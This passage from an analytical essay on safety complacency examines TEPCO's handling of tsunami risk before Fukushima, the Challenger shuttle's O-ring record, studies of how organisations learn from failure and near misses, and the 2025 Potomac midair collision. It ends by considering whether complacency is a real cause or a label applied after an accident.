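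The tsunami record went back only about 400 years. Designers of nuclear plants generally ignore events that occur less than once in a million years, and 400 years without a huge tsunami can't show that one is anywhere near that rare. Japanese researchers later found layers of sediment suggesting that huge tsunamis strike the region about once in 1,000 years, most recently in 869. If they come at that rate, a 400-year record has about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

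In July 2002, five months after the engineering society published its method, a government earthquake-research body warned that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO left the question to the engineering society's continuing research. TEPCO had another chance to act in 2006, when a trainee at its headquarters worked out what waves of increasing height would do to unit 5 and what might protect it. TEPCO now says that some of the trainee's ideas for protecting the unit were good, but that nobody considered them seriously because staff trusted the official method.

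The 2008 calculation applied the government's warning to the plant. According to TEPCO's analysis, the company questioned the result and asked the engineering society to review it. But Okuyama, using testimony from trials held between 2017 and 2019, reports that the civil engineers who studied tsunamis for TEPCO had already concluded that they must accept the warning, and were planning breakwaters and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to keep the old design height until the society had finished its research. Makoto Takao, who led the engineers, testified that he "lost heart", and his superior described the decision as "buying time".

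Kazuhiko Yamashita, a manager in the department above the engineers, told prosecutors that the 15.7-metre figure made him uncomfortable and that building for it seemed unrealistic. He admitted there was no particular scientific reason to overrule the engineers. A year later the engineers proposed a team from several departments to look at countermeasures, and the company turned that down too. A manager objected that busy manufacturers could not be expected to work on the problem while the water level was still undecided, which it was because Muto had referred the question to the society. TEPCO did form a working group in August 2010, after the person coordinating the issue warned that waiting for the society would cause more delay.

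TEPCO's summary of the cause, that "we judged the possibility of a tsunami strike exceeding expectations to be low", therefore leaves out a disagreement. The people who knew most about tsunamis thought the plant needed protection, but the people with authority did not. In the summer of 2008 Muto saw a graph with an estimated frequency of about once in 1,000 years for a wave above the design height, and once in tens of thousands of years for one above 10 metres. These managers probably thought a large tsunami was possible, but they were still complacent, because they acted as if it were too unlikely to matter when the evidence put its probability far above the industry's usual cut-off.

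Concern about earthquakes drew attention away from tsunamis. Japan had strict rules for earthquake resistance, and an earthquake in 2007 damaged another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, so operators concentrated on strengthening buildings. The authorities added a clause about tsunamis when they revised the earthquake guidelines in 2006, but Acton and Hibbs report that no tsunami expert helped draft it.

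### Three warnings from abroad

Three foreign plants had accidents that resembled parts of what later happened at Fukushima. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and cut off part of its power. In March 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost its outside power supply, and its emergency generators then failed to start. In December 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of the Madras plant in India.

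TEPCO studied the flood at Blayais and found that the plant's flood walls had not allowed for the force of waves. Japanese designs already assumed the worst conceivable tides and tsunamis, so the company saw nothing to change. After the Maanshan accident, it reported that its own inspection and maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely, and the Japanese authorities accepted this. The Madras accident rated zero on the international scale of nuclear events, so TEPCO didn't evaluate it, although it did begin a long-term review of how watertight its pumps were.

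In the first two cases, TEPCO's staff asked whether the cause of the foreign accident could occur at their own plants. They could nearly always answer no, because the exact cause of an accident rarely recurs. They did not ask how they would cope if they lost all power for some other reason, which would have been a useful question even for an engineer who was right about the flood walls.

The French authorities treated Blayais as a general failure of hazard assessment. They ordered all nineteen French nuclear stations to reconsider every way they might flood and to waterproof the rooms containing emergency equipment. The work took seven years and cost €110 million, or about €6 million a station. So the same accident could persuade a regulator to act before a meltdown.

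TEPCO admits that its staff had other reasons for not examining Blayais more closely. Extra measures would have added cost and work. Staff also worried that if they conceded that conditions could exceed what a plant was designed for, a court might cancel its licence or the authorities might order a long shutdown.

### When preparing means admitting danger

Japanese operators had told the public for decades that nuclear plants were safe, and many in the industry came to believe that a severe accident would not happen, a belief known in Japan as the "safety myth". TEPCO says its own publicity contributed. Official policy was to explain that nuclear power is dangerous and therefore needs careful control, and staff had a script for this. But the company preferred not to discuss specific risks, and visitors heard only that the plants were safe on the whole. In 2001 the power companies set out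 to bring a million visitors to their plants, and many employees from other departments helped guide them. After the accident, some of these employees told TEPCO they regretted having said the plants were absolutely safe.

This made new precautions hard to explain. If TEPCO announced that a plant needed protection from larger tsunamis, residents could reasonably ask whether it had been safe until then. Managers expected residents and regulators to demand perfect protection, and a shutdown until it was in place. In June 2008 an official whose job was to represent the public's point of view attended an internal discussion of the 15.7-metre estimate, but the company did not publish the figure. TEPCO reported it to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

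The industry also feared the courts. Residents had sued to cancel the licence of the Ikata plant, which belonged to another company. When the government considered making severe-accident measures compulsory, the power companies' federation objected strongly, partly because a new legal requirement might suggest that existing plants fell short. Kitamura holds opponents of nuclear power partly responsible. He argues that because the two sides never discussed safety together and met mainly in court, supporters became trapped in a position where they could not propose improvements. That is plausible, but the operators had themselves promised complete safety, and they could have defended a lawsuit by showing that they kept improving their plants.

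An organisation can lose precautions in this way even if its managers don't believe its assurances, as long as the public has heard them. On 3 March 2011, TEPCO employees met government officials who were about to publish a new assessment of tsunamis on the same coast. The employees asked them to change wording that suggested huge tsunamis had struck repeatedly. The officials' next draft added that there was not enough data to tell whether they had. People who thought the danger imaginary would have had less reason to worry about the wording, although TEPCO says it only wanted the text to be accurate.

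### The risk register and the negative spiral

In November 2010, TEPCO's nuclear risk committee considered a scenario listed under severe accidents beyond the plant's design. The scenario was that regulators might start regulating such accidents, which could force the company to buy expensive equipment, modify old reactors and face a revived lawsuit. The committee did not propose a scenario in which such an accident happened, and neither did the company-wide committee that reviewed the entry in February 2011, a month before the tsunami.

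This is some of the strongest evidence about what TEPCO's managers believed, because they wrote it before the accident for their own use. They could imagine losing money over severe accidents only because other people might take such accidents seriously.

In its analysis, TEPCO also asks why this happened when, it insists, every nuclear executive considered safety the top priority. It explains this with a diagram called the "negative spiral", in which about twenty boxes and arrows connect three weaknesses: poor safety awareness, poor technical skill and a poor ability to discuss risk with outsiders. One path through the diagram goes as follows.

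1. Managers assume that the plants are already safe enough, so they turn to the capacity factor, which is the share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces.
2. They pay whatever it takes to avoid shutdowns, and rely on manufacturers and contractors to do the work quickly.
3. The company's own engineers get less practice and become less able to devise cheap safety measures or to debate with regulators.
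4. Since they cannot explain why a plant may keep running while it still needs improvements, they avoid admitting that it needs any.
5. They come to want to believe that the plants are safe enough, which brings them back to the first step.

According to TEPCO, the company would spend tens of billions of yen to repair a crack in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core, because a crack could force a long shutdown. The repair did not make the plant safer. TEPCO did not install watertight battery rooms, which would have made the plant safer but would not have produced any more electricity.

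In the archetypes of Marais and Leveson, trouble brings inspectors back and corrects the neglect. Inspectors did come back to TEPCO after it emerged in 2002 that employees had falsified inspection records, but they focused on procedures and paperwork. TEPCO wrote thick manuals and began to record every minor defect, and its staff came to think that satisfying the inspectors was enough. The company also checked its own safety culture every year and found no sign of decline.

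The diagram is persuasive as a description, but TEPCO drew it after the accident, knowing the outcome, and did not measure any of the links the arrows represent. A loop also has no first cause, so TEPCO could as easily have started it with money or lack of skill as with the belief in safety.

### Cost, skill and other explanations

TEPCO's analysis could support several explanations in which belief plays little part. One is the cost of protection, although cheaper measures were available. The seawall that TEPCO priced in 2008 would have cost several tens of billions of yen, but the Japan Atomic Power Company spent 33 million yen fitting waterproof doors and barriers to buildings at its Tokai-2 plant in 2008 and 2009. It also built a wall around the seawater pumps. It had sealed only one of the two pump pits when the tsunami struck in March 2011, but that pit stayed dry and two of the three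 emergency generators kept their cooling.

A rough calculation shows that cost can explain why TEPCO did not build a seawall, but not why it took no cheaper precautions. Suppose TEPCO put the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres at one in 30,000, in line with the graph that Muto saw. By July 2020 it had paid about 9.5 trillion yen in compensation for the accident, so preventing a loss of that size would be worth about 320 million yen a year on average. A seawall costing 30 billion yen would take nearly a century to pay for itself, and a manager who looked only at compensation could sensibly have refused it. Waterproofing that cost a billion yen, thirty times the price at Tokai-2, would have paid for itself in just over three years if it worked.

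TEPCO says its engineers thought only of keeping the water out completely, partly because they assumed that residents and regulators would accept nothing less. They neglected defence in depth, the principle of planning each layer of protection as if the layer before it had failed. If they had assumed that the seawall would fail, they would have thought of making the doors watertight. However, a document for a February 2008 meeting with TEPCO's president listed better waterproofing among the measures to examine.

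The pressure to keep plants running is a stronger rival explanation. The 2007 earthquake had cut TEPCO's output, and management demanded more from the nuclear division. Okuyama adds that the nuclear compensation law weakened operators' reason to prevent an accident by promising them government help after one. The government's support body did cover nearly all of the 9.5 trillion yen, so TEPCO may have been like the owner in the model who bears only a small part of the loss. But Acton and Hibbs report that Japanese operators, unlike nearly all others in the world, had unlimited liability for accidents, apparently at their own request, to show local people how confident they were. Operators who thought an accident at all likely would be unlikely to have asked for that unless they expected a rescue.

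Lack of skill also explains some of the failure. The tsunami specialists were civil engineers who knew about seawalls but not about what floodwater would do to a reactor's electrical equipment, while the reactor engineers knew little about tsunamis. Each group could have made an honest mistake that the other would have corrected. But the tsunami specialists saw this problem and asked for a joint team, and their superiors refused.

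TEPCO also argues, correctly, that nobody had an accepted method for calculating the probability of a tsunami. The available method combined the votes of experts, and the answer depended heavily on which experts took part. The reactor-safety department waited for the method to be ready before proposing expensive measures, because it did not think it could justify them otherwise. But TEPCO required proof before acting on the 15.7-metre estimate, while it kept relying on the 5.7-metre design height, which depended on an unproven assumption about the trench. A preference for the convenient answer explains this uneven treatment better than scientific caution does.

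These explanations are compatible. If TEPCO's managers had taken the risk of a severe accident seriously, they would still have faced costs and production targets and might still have refused the seawall. But they would have had much less reason to refuse a joint team or waterproof doors. The belief therefore seems to have mattered most for the cheap precautions, which might have been enough to prevent the worst of the accident.

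### Onagawa and the American measures

The Onagawa nuclear plant, about 75 miles north of Fukushima Daiichi, belongs to a different company, Tohoku Electric, but had the same national regulator and faced the same earthquake and tsunami. The tsunami devastated the town of Onagawa, and the plant lost four of its five power lines but escaped serious damage. Acton and Hibbs explain that before construction, a civil engineer who knew the area's history of tsunamis had insisted that the company move the site to higher ground, further from the sea. According to Kitamura, TEPCO had chosen low ground for Fukushima Daiichi to save electricity on pumping up seawater.

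Onagawa shows that the rules and technology of the time did not make the accident inevitable. It is weaker evidence about complacency in general, because the engineer could expect large waves without doubting the safety of reactors. He also made his case before construction began, when a company can change its plans fairly cheaply, whereas TEPCO's engineers were asking their superiors to admit a fault in a plant that had been running since 1971.

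American plants are a closer comparison for the problem TEPCO faced after 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered operators to prepare for the loss of a large part of a plant to fire or explosion, for example after an aircraft strike. Operators had to be able to keep the reactor core and the stored fuel cool whatever had caused the damage, so the same plans would apply after a tsunami. The requirement is known as B.5.b, after a section of the order.

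During the accident, workers at Fukushima Daiichi pumped water into the reactors from fire engines and ran instruments and valves from batteries, some taken from their own cars. TEPCO says that these steps closely resembled what the American measures required, and that preparing them in advance might have slowed the accident. Okuyama reports that enough 12-volt batteries did not arrive until the night of 14 March.

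TEPCO had an office in Washington, and its staff visited American plants, but the company says they never noticed the measures. They also missed the significance of published reports that mentioned the measures. Few details were public, so this may have been bad luck. But TEPCO admits that people in the company believed terrorism would not happen in Japan, so they had little reason to ask what the Americans were doing. One American expert told Acton and Hibbs that the US government had encouraged Japan to adopt similar measures.

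The American example has limits. Acton and Hibbs note that experts disagree about how much the measures reduced the risk from a long blackout. Some European experts also thought the Fukushima reactors would probably have met the older American rules on blackouts. And American operators adopted B.5.b because terrorists had just attacked their country and the regulator required it, not because they were more humble than the Japanese.

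### A new safety myth

After the accident Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and much stricter rules. In *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the closing chapter of the ten-year review, Suzuki argues that these rules are producing a new safety myth. He borrows the term "homework" for this style of regulation, in which the regulator sets detailed tasks, the operator completes them, and everyone concludes that the plant is safe. Before 2011 people believed that a severe accident would not happen, and Suzuki suggests that they now believe the regulator has thought of everything, which leaves operators no reason to look for dangers that are not on the list.

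TEPCO now keeps 42 fire engines at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. A TEPCO executive told Okuyama that the number was "extremely irrational", but that the company had gone along with the regulator because the engines were not expensive and did no harm. Okuyama saw about ten of them parked in a row, where one event could disable the whole row. TEPCO replied that it spreads its equipment over high ground and that the regulator had approved the arrangement. The company had also kept its backup equipment together at Fukushima Daiichi. American operators instead share two depots on opposite sides of the country, which can send pumps and generators to any plant within 24 hours.

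Suzuki's comparison with the old myth goes a little too far. The new rules require plans for severe accidents and evacuation, so officials now openly accept that an accident could happen. Some of his evidence also comes from interviews with industry executives, who would benefit from lighter regulation. As a remedy, he proposes that the regulator set goals and let operators decide how to meet them, which would work only if operators were honest about the results.

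A scandal in 2026 raised doubts about that. Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant lies in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. To restart two reactors there, Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking they might experience. It told the regulator that it had generated 20 simulated earthquake waves and picked the one closest to the average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had picked the wave they wanted and then chosen the other 19 to make it look average. A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found misconduct in at least 208. It lacked the documents to judge the other 17, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026). The regulator had accepted Chubu's final figure as reasonable in September 2023, after a nine-year review.

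Chubu withdrew its application in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. It submitted an improvement plan in late November, as reported in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

The case supports Suzuki's complaint that passing the test can replace making the plant safe as the goal. It is less clear that anyone at Chubu was complacent. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports the committee's finding that employees felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data. People under such pressure may understate a danger without believing that it is small. Chubu had also once been more careful about earthquakes. Some years before the Fukushima accident, it strengthened Hamaoka beyond what the rules required, and Acton and Hibbs cited it as an example of a company that wanted a wider margin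 of safety.

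## How a safe record produces the belief

TEPCO's tsunami defences relied on a 400-year record that contained no huge wave. Most organisations have much shorter records but often reason the same way, treating each safe year or voyage as further proof that the next will be safe too. How much confidence a safe record justifies can partly be calculated.

### What a run without failures can show

By January 1986, NASA's space shuttles had flown 24 missions and returned from all of them. If every flight had the same independent chance p of destroying the shuttle, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − p)^24. With p at 5%, such a run would happen 29% of the time. It would happen less than 5% of the time only if p were above about 12%, a figure statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. By that standard, NASA's record ruled out a failure rate of one in five flights, but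 not one in ten.

For longer runs, the "rule of three" is a shortcut for estimating the upper bound, which is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support a failure rate of one in 100,000 from its flight record alone. At one flight a day, that would take more than 800 years.

People usually have evidence about a machine besides its record. If they have tested its parts thoroughly, they can reasonably put the risk well below the upper bound. But the rule assumes that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones. That is doubtful if an airport takes on more traffic, or if an AI developer cites the safe release of weaker models as evidence that a stronger one is safe.

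### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the shuttle program's 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from one of the two solid-fuel boosters through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers.

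The 24 safe flights did little to settle this disagreement. If the engineers were right, a run that long had a 79% chance, and if the managers were right, it was almost certain. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely to be right before the first flight should have given the managers' figure only a 56% chance after the 24th. NASA eventually flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two of them, or about one loss per 68 flights.

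NASA also had a much longer record. The range safety official had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that very careful work might bring the rate below one in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that officials cited NASA's history of success but declined to calculate a failure rate from history.

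The safe landings also hid evidence that the boosters were not working as designed. Engineers who examined them after each flight sometimes found that hot gas had eroded the O-rings or blown past them. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers expected no crack and cannot predict how deep the next one will be.

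The commission later sorted the flights by temperature. O-rings showed heat damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, and on all three colder launches. Challenger took off at about 36°F (2°C). Anyone who counted only lost shuttles would have seen 24 successes, with no difference between the warm and cold launches.

### How O-ring damage became normal

Many writers blamed the accident on "groupthink", in which a close-knit group suppresses doubts to preserve agreement. They pointed to a teleconference the night before the launch, at which managers overruled engineers who argued for a delay because of the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Roberto (2008) summarises her argument in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, pointing out that 34 people took part in the teleconference and some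 of them did not know each other.

Vaughan looked instead at the decisions of the preceding years. At first, nobody expected the O-rings to erode, so when an early shuttle came back with slight erosion, engineers treated it as an anomaly. After it happened again, they began to expect it and reasoned that the joint had enough backup to keep the flight safe. They then accepted deeper erosion. Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it yet.

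The engineers could not observe the O-rings in flight, so they inspected them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, for example with heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. By the night of the teleconference, managers wanted data proving that the cold was dangerous, and the engineers did not have enough. Without the string of safe flights, the managers might have asked for proof that launching in the cold was safe.

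Feynman and Vaughan disagree about the people involved. Feynman thought that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", perhaps to impress outsiders or to reassure themselves. Vaughan found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. If Vaughan is right, an organisation can become far more confident than its evidence allows without anybody in it being reckless, and telling managers to be more careful would do little good.

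### Three theories of success

The management researchers Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, used the accident to compare three theories about what happens after a success:

- The next success is neither more nor less likely, because the odds are fixed, as with a coin.
- The next success is more likely, because people have learned how to do the job.
- The next success is less likely, because people become confident and take less care. A failure has the opposite effect.

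"Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks" (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) argues that repeated success made NASA's decision-makers more confident while the real risk was growing. It blames a process it calls "fine-tuning". Engineers add safety margins because they are unsure how a machine will behave. After enough successes the margins look wasteful, so people trim them to save money or improve performance. Since each cut usually does no visible harm, they keep cutting until something breaks.

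In Feynman's account of the shuttle's main engines, for example, NASA at first seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it planned to use an engine, a safety factor of two. Cracks then appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. NASA limited the blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks, which left no safety factor. Some people also argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

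More than one of these theories can be true at once, because a team may become both more skilful and less careful. Determining which effect is larger requires evidence.

### Do organisations learn more from failure?

*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, used the history of orbital rockets to study how organisations learn from success and failure. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they studied more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used a statistical model to predict the outcome of each launch from the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. These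 percentages describe how quickly past launches stopped predicting new ones, and the study did not test what engineers remembered.

Madsen and Desai illustrate the difference with two shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the damage. A few months later foam struck the wing of Columbia, which broke up on its return in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A major investigation followed and produced 29 recommendations. Desai says in the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that NASA responded so differently because it classed one flight as a success and the other as a failure.

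The statistics are less convincing than the example. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated random sequences of 1,000 attempts. Every attempt had a 1% chance of failing, whatever had happened before, so there was nothing to learn from earlier attempts. But when they predicted each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures, the standard method in this field, past failures seemed to make later failures less likely and past successes seemed to make them more likely. The problem remained when they raised the failure rate to levels like those of early rockets.

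This happens because, among attempts with the same number of earlier failures, the one that fails always comes after the most successes. For example, the attempts that follow the second failure are all successes until the third failure, which ends the group. In a regression this pattern looks exactly like complacency, even if the data came from a random number generator. Bennett and Snyder also showed that the usual significance tests do not work properly on running totals.

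They then tried the standard method on real records of American liver transplants. Past failures appeared to help, but only about half as much as they had in comparable random data. They found no direct evidence of learning when they used a method without the flaw, which looked only at the last few operations. If anything, a patient was more likely to die within a day of the operation when the centre's previous patient had done so.

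Bennett and Snyder do not claim to have refuted Madsen and Desai, whose model had extra controls that may reduce the problem. But until someone repeats the launch study with a sounder method, it is weak evidence that success makes the next failure more likely. Even if its results hold, the study found little learning from success, which is a milder result than finding that success does harm.

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler measured how much effort organisations put into safety. They began with NASA. After the Challenger accident, the agency hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its procedures, but deadlines gradually became more important again, according to UT Austin's *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016). NASA flew 87 missions between the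 Challenger and Columbia accidents without losing a shuttle. Even if the true risk was one in 68 per flight, a run that long would happen more than a quarter of the time.

Haunschild and colleagues then tested the pattern on pharmaceutical companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004 (146 companies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*). After a serious drug error, a company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about the results. It also turned away from other goals, such as innovation. The effect weakened over time, and further errors followed as companies returned to their other goals.

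Polidoro gives several reasons for the weakening. The public and the press lose interest, new products and cost cuts come to seem more urgent, and early success in preventing a repeat creates a false sense of security. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* adds staff turnover and changes of leadership. Of these reasons, only the false sense of security is complacency. A company can forget a lesson when experienced staff retire, without anyone becoming more confident. Polidoro's study therefore supports the claim that safety effort fades when nothing goes wrong, but it does not separate overconfidence from the other reasons.

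### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not, often by luck. Engineers often recommend studying near misses because organisations can learn from them without anybody getting hurt. But NASA treated two near misses, the O-ring damage and the foam on Atlantis, as successes.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley describe an experiment in which participants judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had launched on time without settling a colleague's concern about the design. One group read that the mission succeeded, another that it failed, and a third that the craft ran into trouble and survived only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, and the third group rated the manager about as highly as the first group did.

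In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it in dangerous weather. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to drive than those who did not, although both groups faced the same odds. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made those odds feel less dangerous.

The effect depends on how people see the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using scenarios about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A safety officer could describe the same storm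 as one that left the house undamaged or one that dropped a tree a few feet from the bedroom.

These were mostly hypothetical choices, but Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern among American airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Between 1990 and 2007, airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger.

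Outside the laboratory, it can be reasonable to find a near miss reassuring. The probability of an accident is the chance that trouble starts multiplied by the chance that it ends in disaster. If a town knows how often its river rises and is unsure only whether its new floodgate works, a flood that the gate holds back is evidence that the risk is lower than the town had thought.

The O-rings were a different case, because the engineers had not expected them to be damaged. Suppose they had thought that O-ring damage would occur on one flight in 1,000 and that half of those flights would end in disaster, a risk of one in 2,000. After damage on seven of 24 flights, they should have put the chance of damage at about 29%. None of the seven was fatal, but Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb for small samples, would still give the next flight with damage a one-in-nine chance of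 being fatal. The risk per flight is then about 3%, more than 60 times the original estimate, so seven harmless incidents should have worried the engineers much more than none.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a corridor along the Potomac River that passed close to one runway's approach path.

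Near misses were common at the airport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, counted 944,179 commercial operations there between October 2021 and December 2024. It found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters in that period, or about 13 a day (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of them, or about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

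By the rule of three, 39 months without a collision are compatible with an average of up to three in that time, or nearly one a year, even though nearly a million operations without one sounds like overwhelming evidence of safety. The airport had gone much longer without a collision, but the older years were weaker evidence because traffic had since grown and the mix of aircraft had changed.

The safe record affected the controller. Controllers at the airport relied heavily on "visual separation", in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he could see the jet and asked for visual separation, and the controller agreed both times. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that, according to the agency's analysis, the controller probably did not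 expect a conflict. Visual separation had worked so many times that it was harder to notice when it was failing, especially under a heavy workload. About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller had 12 aircraft on his frequency.

The other effect may have been on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designed the route and ran the control tower. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes in the probable cause the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Some of those recommendations came from a working group on helicopters, which air traffic staff formed after an aeroplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings,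 Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the group recommended moving or removing Route 4, but the FAA did neither. After the collision, it closed the part of the route near the airport.

So the near misses alarmed some people and not others, much as the 15.7-metre estimate had at TEPCO. The FAA may have refused to move the route because it thought a collision very unlikely or because the move would have been inconvenient, and we can't tell which from the NTSB's finding. Some of the causes also had nothing to do with the safe record. The helicopter was flying at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot limit, partly because the Army had not made its pilots aware of how far their altimeters could be wrong. Its crew also missed the instruction to pass behind the jet because someone aboard pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds while the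 controller was giving it.

### How success erodes the effort behind it

Karen Marais, Joseph Saleh and Nancy Leveson represent this kind of decline as one of the balancing loops described earlier, in which people cut safety effort when accidents become rare and restore it when accidents return. The accidents return only after a delay. Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that this delay misleads managers partly because they can measure performance in the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over a long period.

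The model of precautions used for the Titanic and Fukushima can show how long the delay might be. Suppose managers correctly believe at first that the chance of an accident without precautions would be 10% a year. They spend 4.6, which reduces the actual chance to one in 1,000. After every year without an accident, they lower their estimate of the danger by a tenth and adjust their spending to match. No single cut is large, but after 22 years they are spending half as much and the actual risk has risen tenfold, to about one in 100 a year. The chance of getting through all 22 years without an accident is still 92%.

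If they go on like this for another 22 years, they will be spending nothing and the chance of an accident will be 10% a year. They still have a 39% chance of getting through all 44 years without an accident. If they do, they could truthfully tell a new director that their cuts had never caused any harm.

This is a slower version of the earlier confusion between the danger with precautions and the danger without them. The better the precautions work, the less people can learn from a safe record about whether they need them. With 4.6 of spending in place, the chance of a year without an accident is 99.9% if the underlying danger is 10%, and 99.99% if it is 1%. Twenty-two such years favour the smaller danger by a ratio of 1.02 to 1, so the managers have almost no reason to change their minds.

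### Levees and calm markets

The same loop appears behind levees, where no engineer is trimming a safety margin. People there may build more as well as drop their precautions. The American geographer Gilbert White argued from the 1940s onwards that flood protection encourages people to build on land that floods. A levee also keeps out the small floods that used to remind them of the danger. Building there can be reasonable, since the land is drier than it was, but it is a mistake if buyers assume the levee will stop every flood or expect the government to pay for the damage.

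In *Learning from History* (2018), Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer looked for this pattern in finance, using records of stock market volatility (how much prices swing) from 60 countries over up to 211 years. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, though the level of volatility alone did not. During those calm periods, lending grew excessively and banks took on more debt relative to their own capital. This fits the economist Hyman Minsky's idea that "stability is destabilizing".

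The study cannot show directly that bankers took risks because they felt safe. Easy credit might calm markets and also cause the later crisis, even if beliefs matter little. But if confidence was the cause, it did more damage than it does behind a levee, because bankers' trust in a calm market can lead them to make the bad loans that cause a crisis, while residents' trust in a levee has no effect on the river.

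## Whether complacency is a cause or a label applied afterwards

Investigators usually attribute an accident to complacency after it has happened, when they already know that somebody's confidence was misplaced. The label may therefore add nothing to the fact that something went wrong. Complacency is a cause only if the accident would have been less likely had people judged the danger correctly, with the same budget, equipment and orders. Nobody can rerun a disaster to test this, so the evidence has to come from experiments, from choices people made before they knew the outcome, and from comparisons with people who had no accident.

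### A new name for the failure

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the best-known criticism of the concept of complacency in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), where they call it a "folk model", an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They object that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to describe.

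SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, lists terms that researchers have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a "low index of suspicion". None of these terms describes a mechanism. An investigator who reports that a controller was self-satisfied still has to explain how self-satisfaction made the controller miss an aircraft.

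The second complaint is that explaining accidents by complacency is circular. Suppose a pilot misses a warning light. An investigator says the pilot was complacent and, when asked for evidence, points to the missed light. This explanation fits every missed warning, so it can never be proved wrong.

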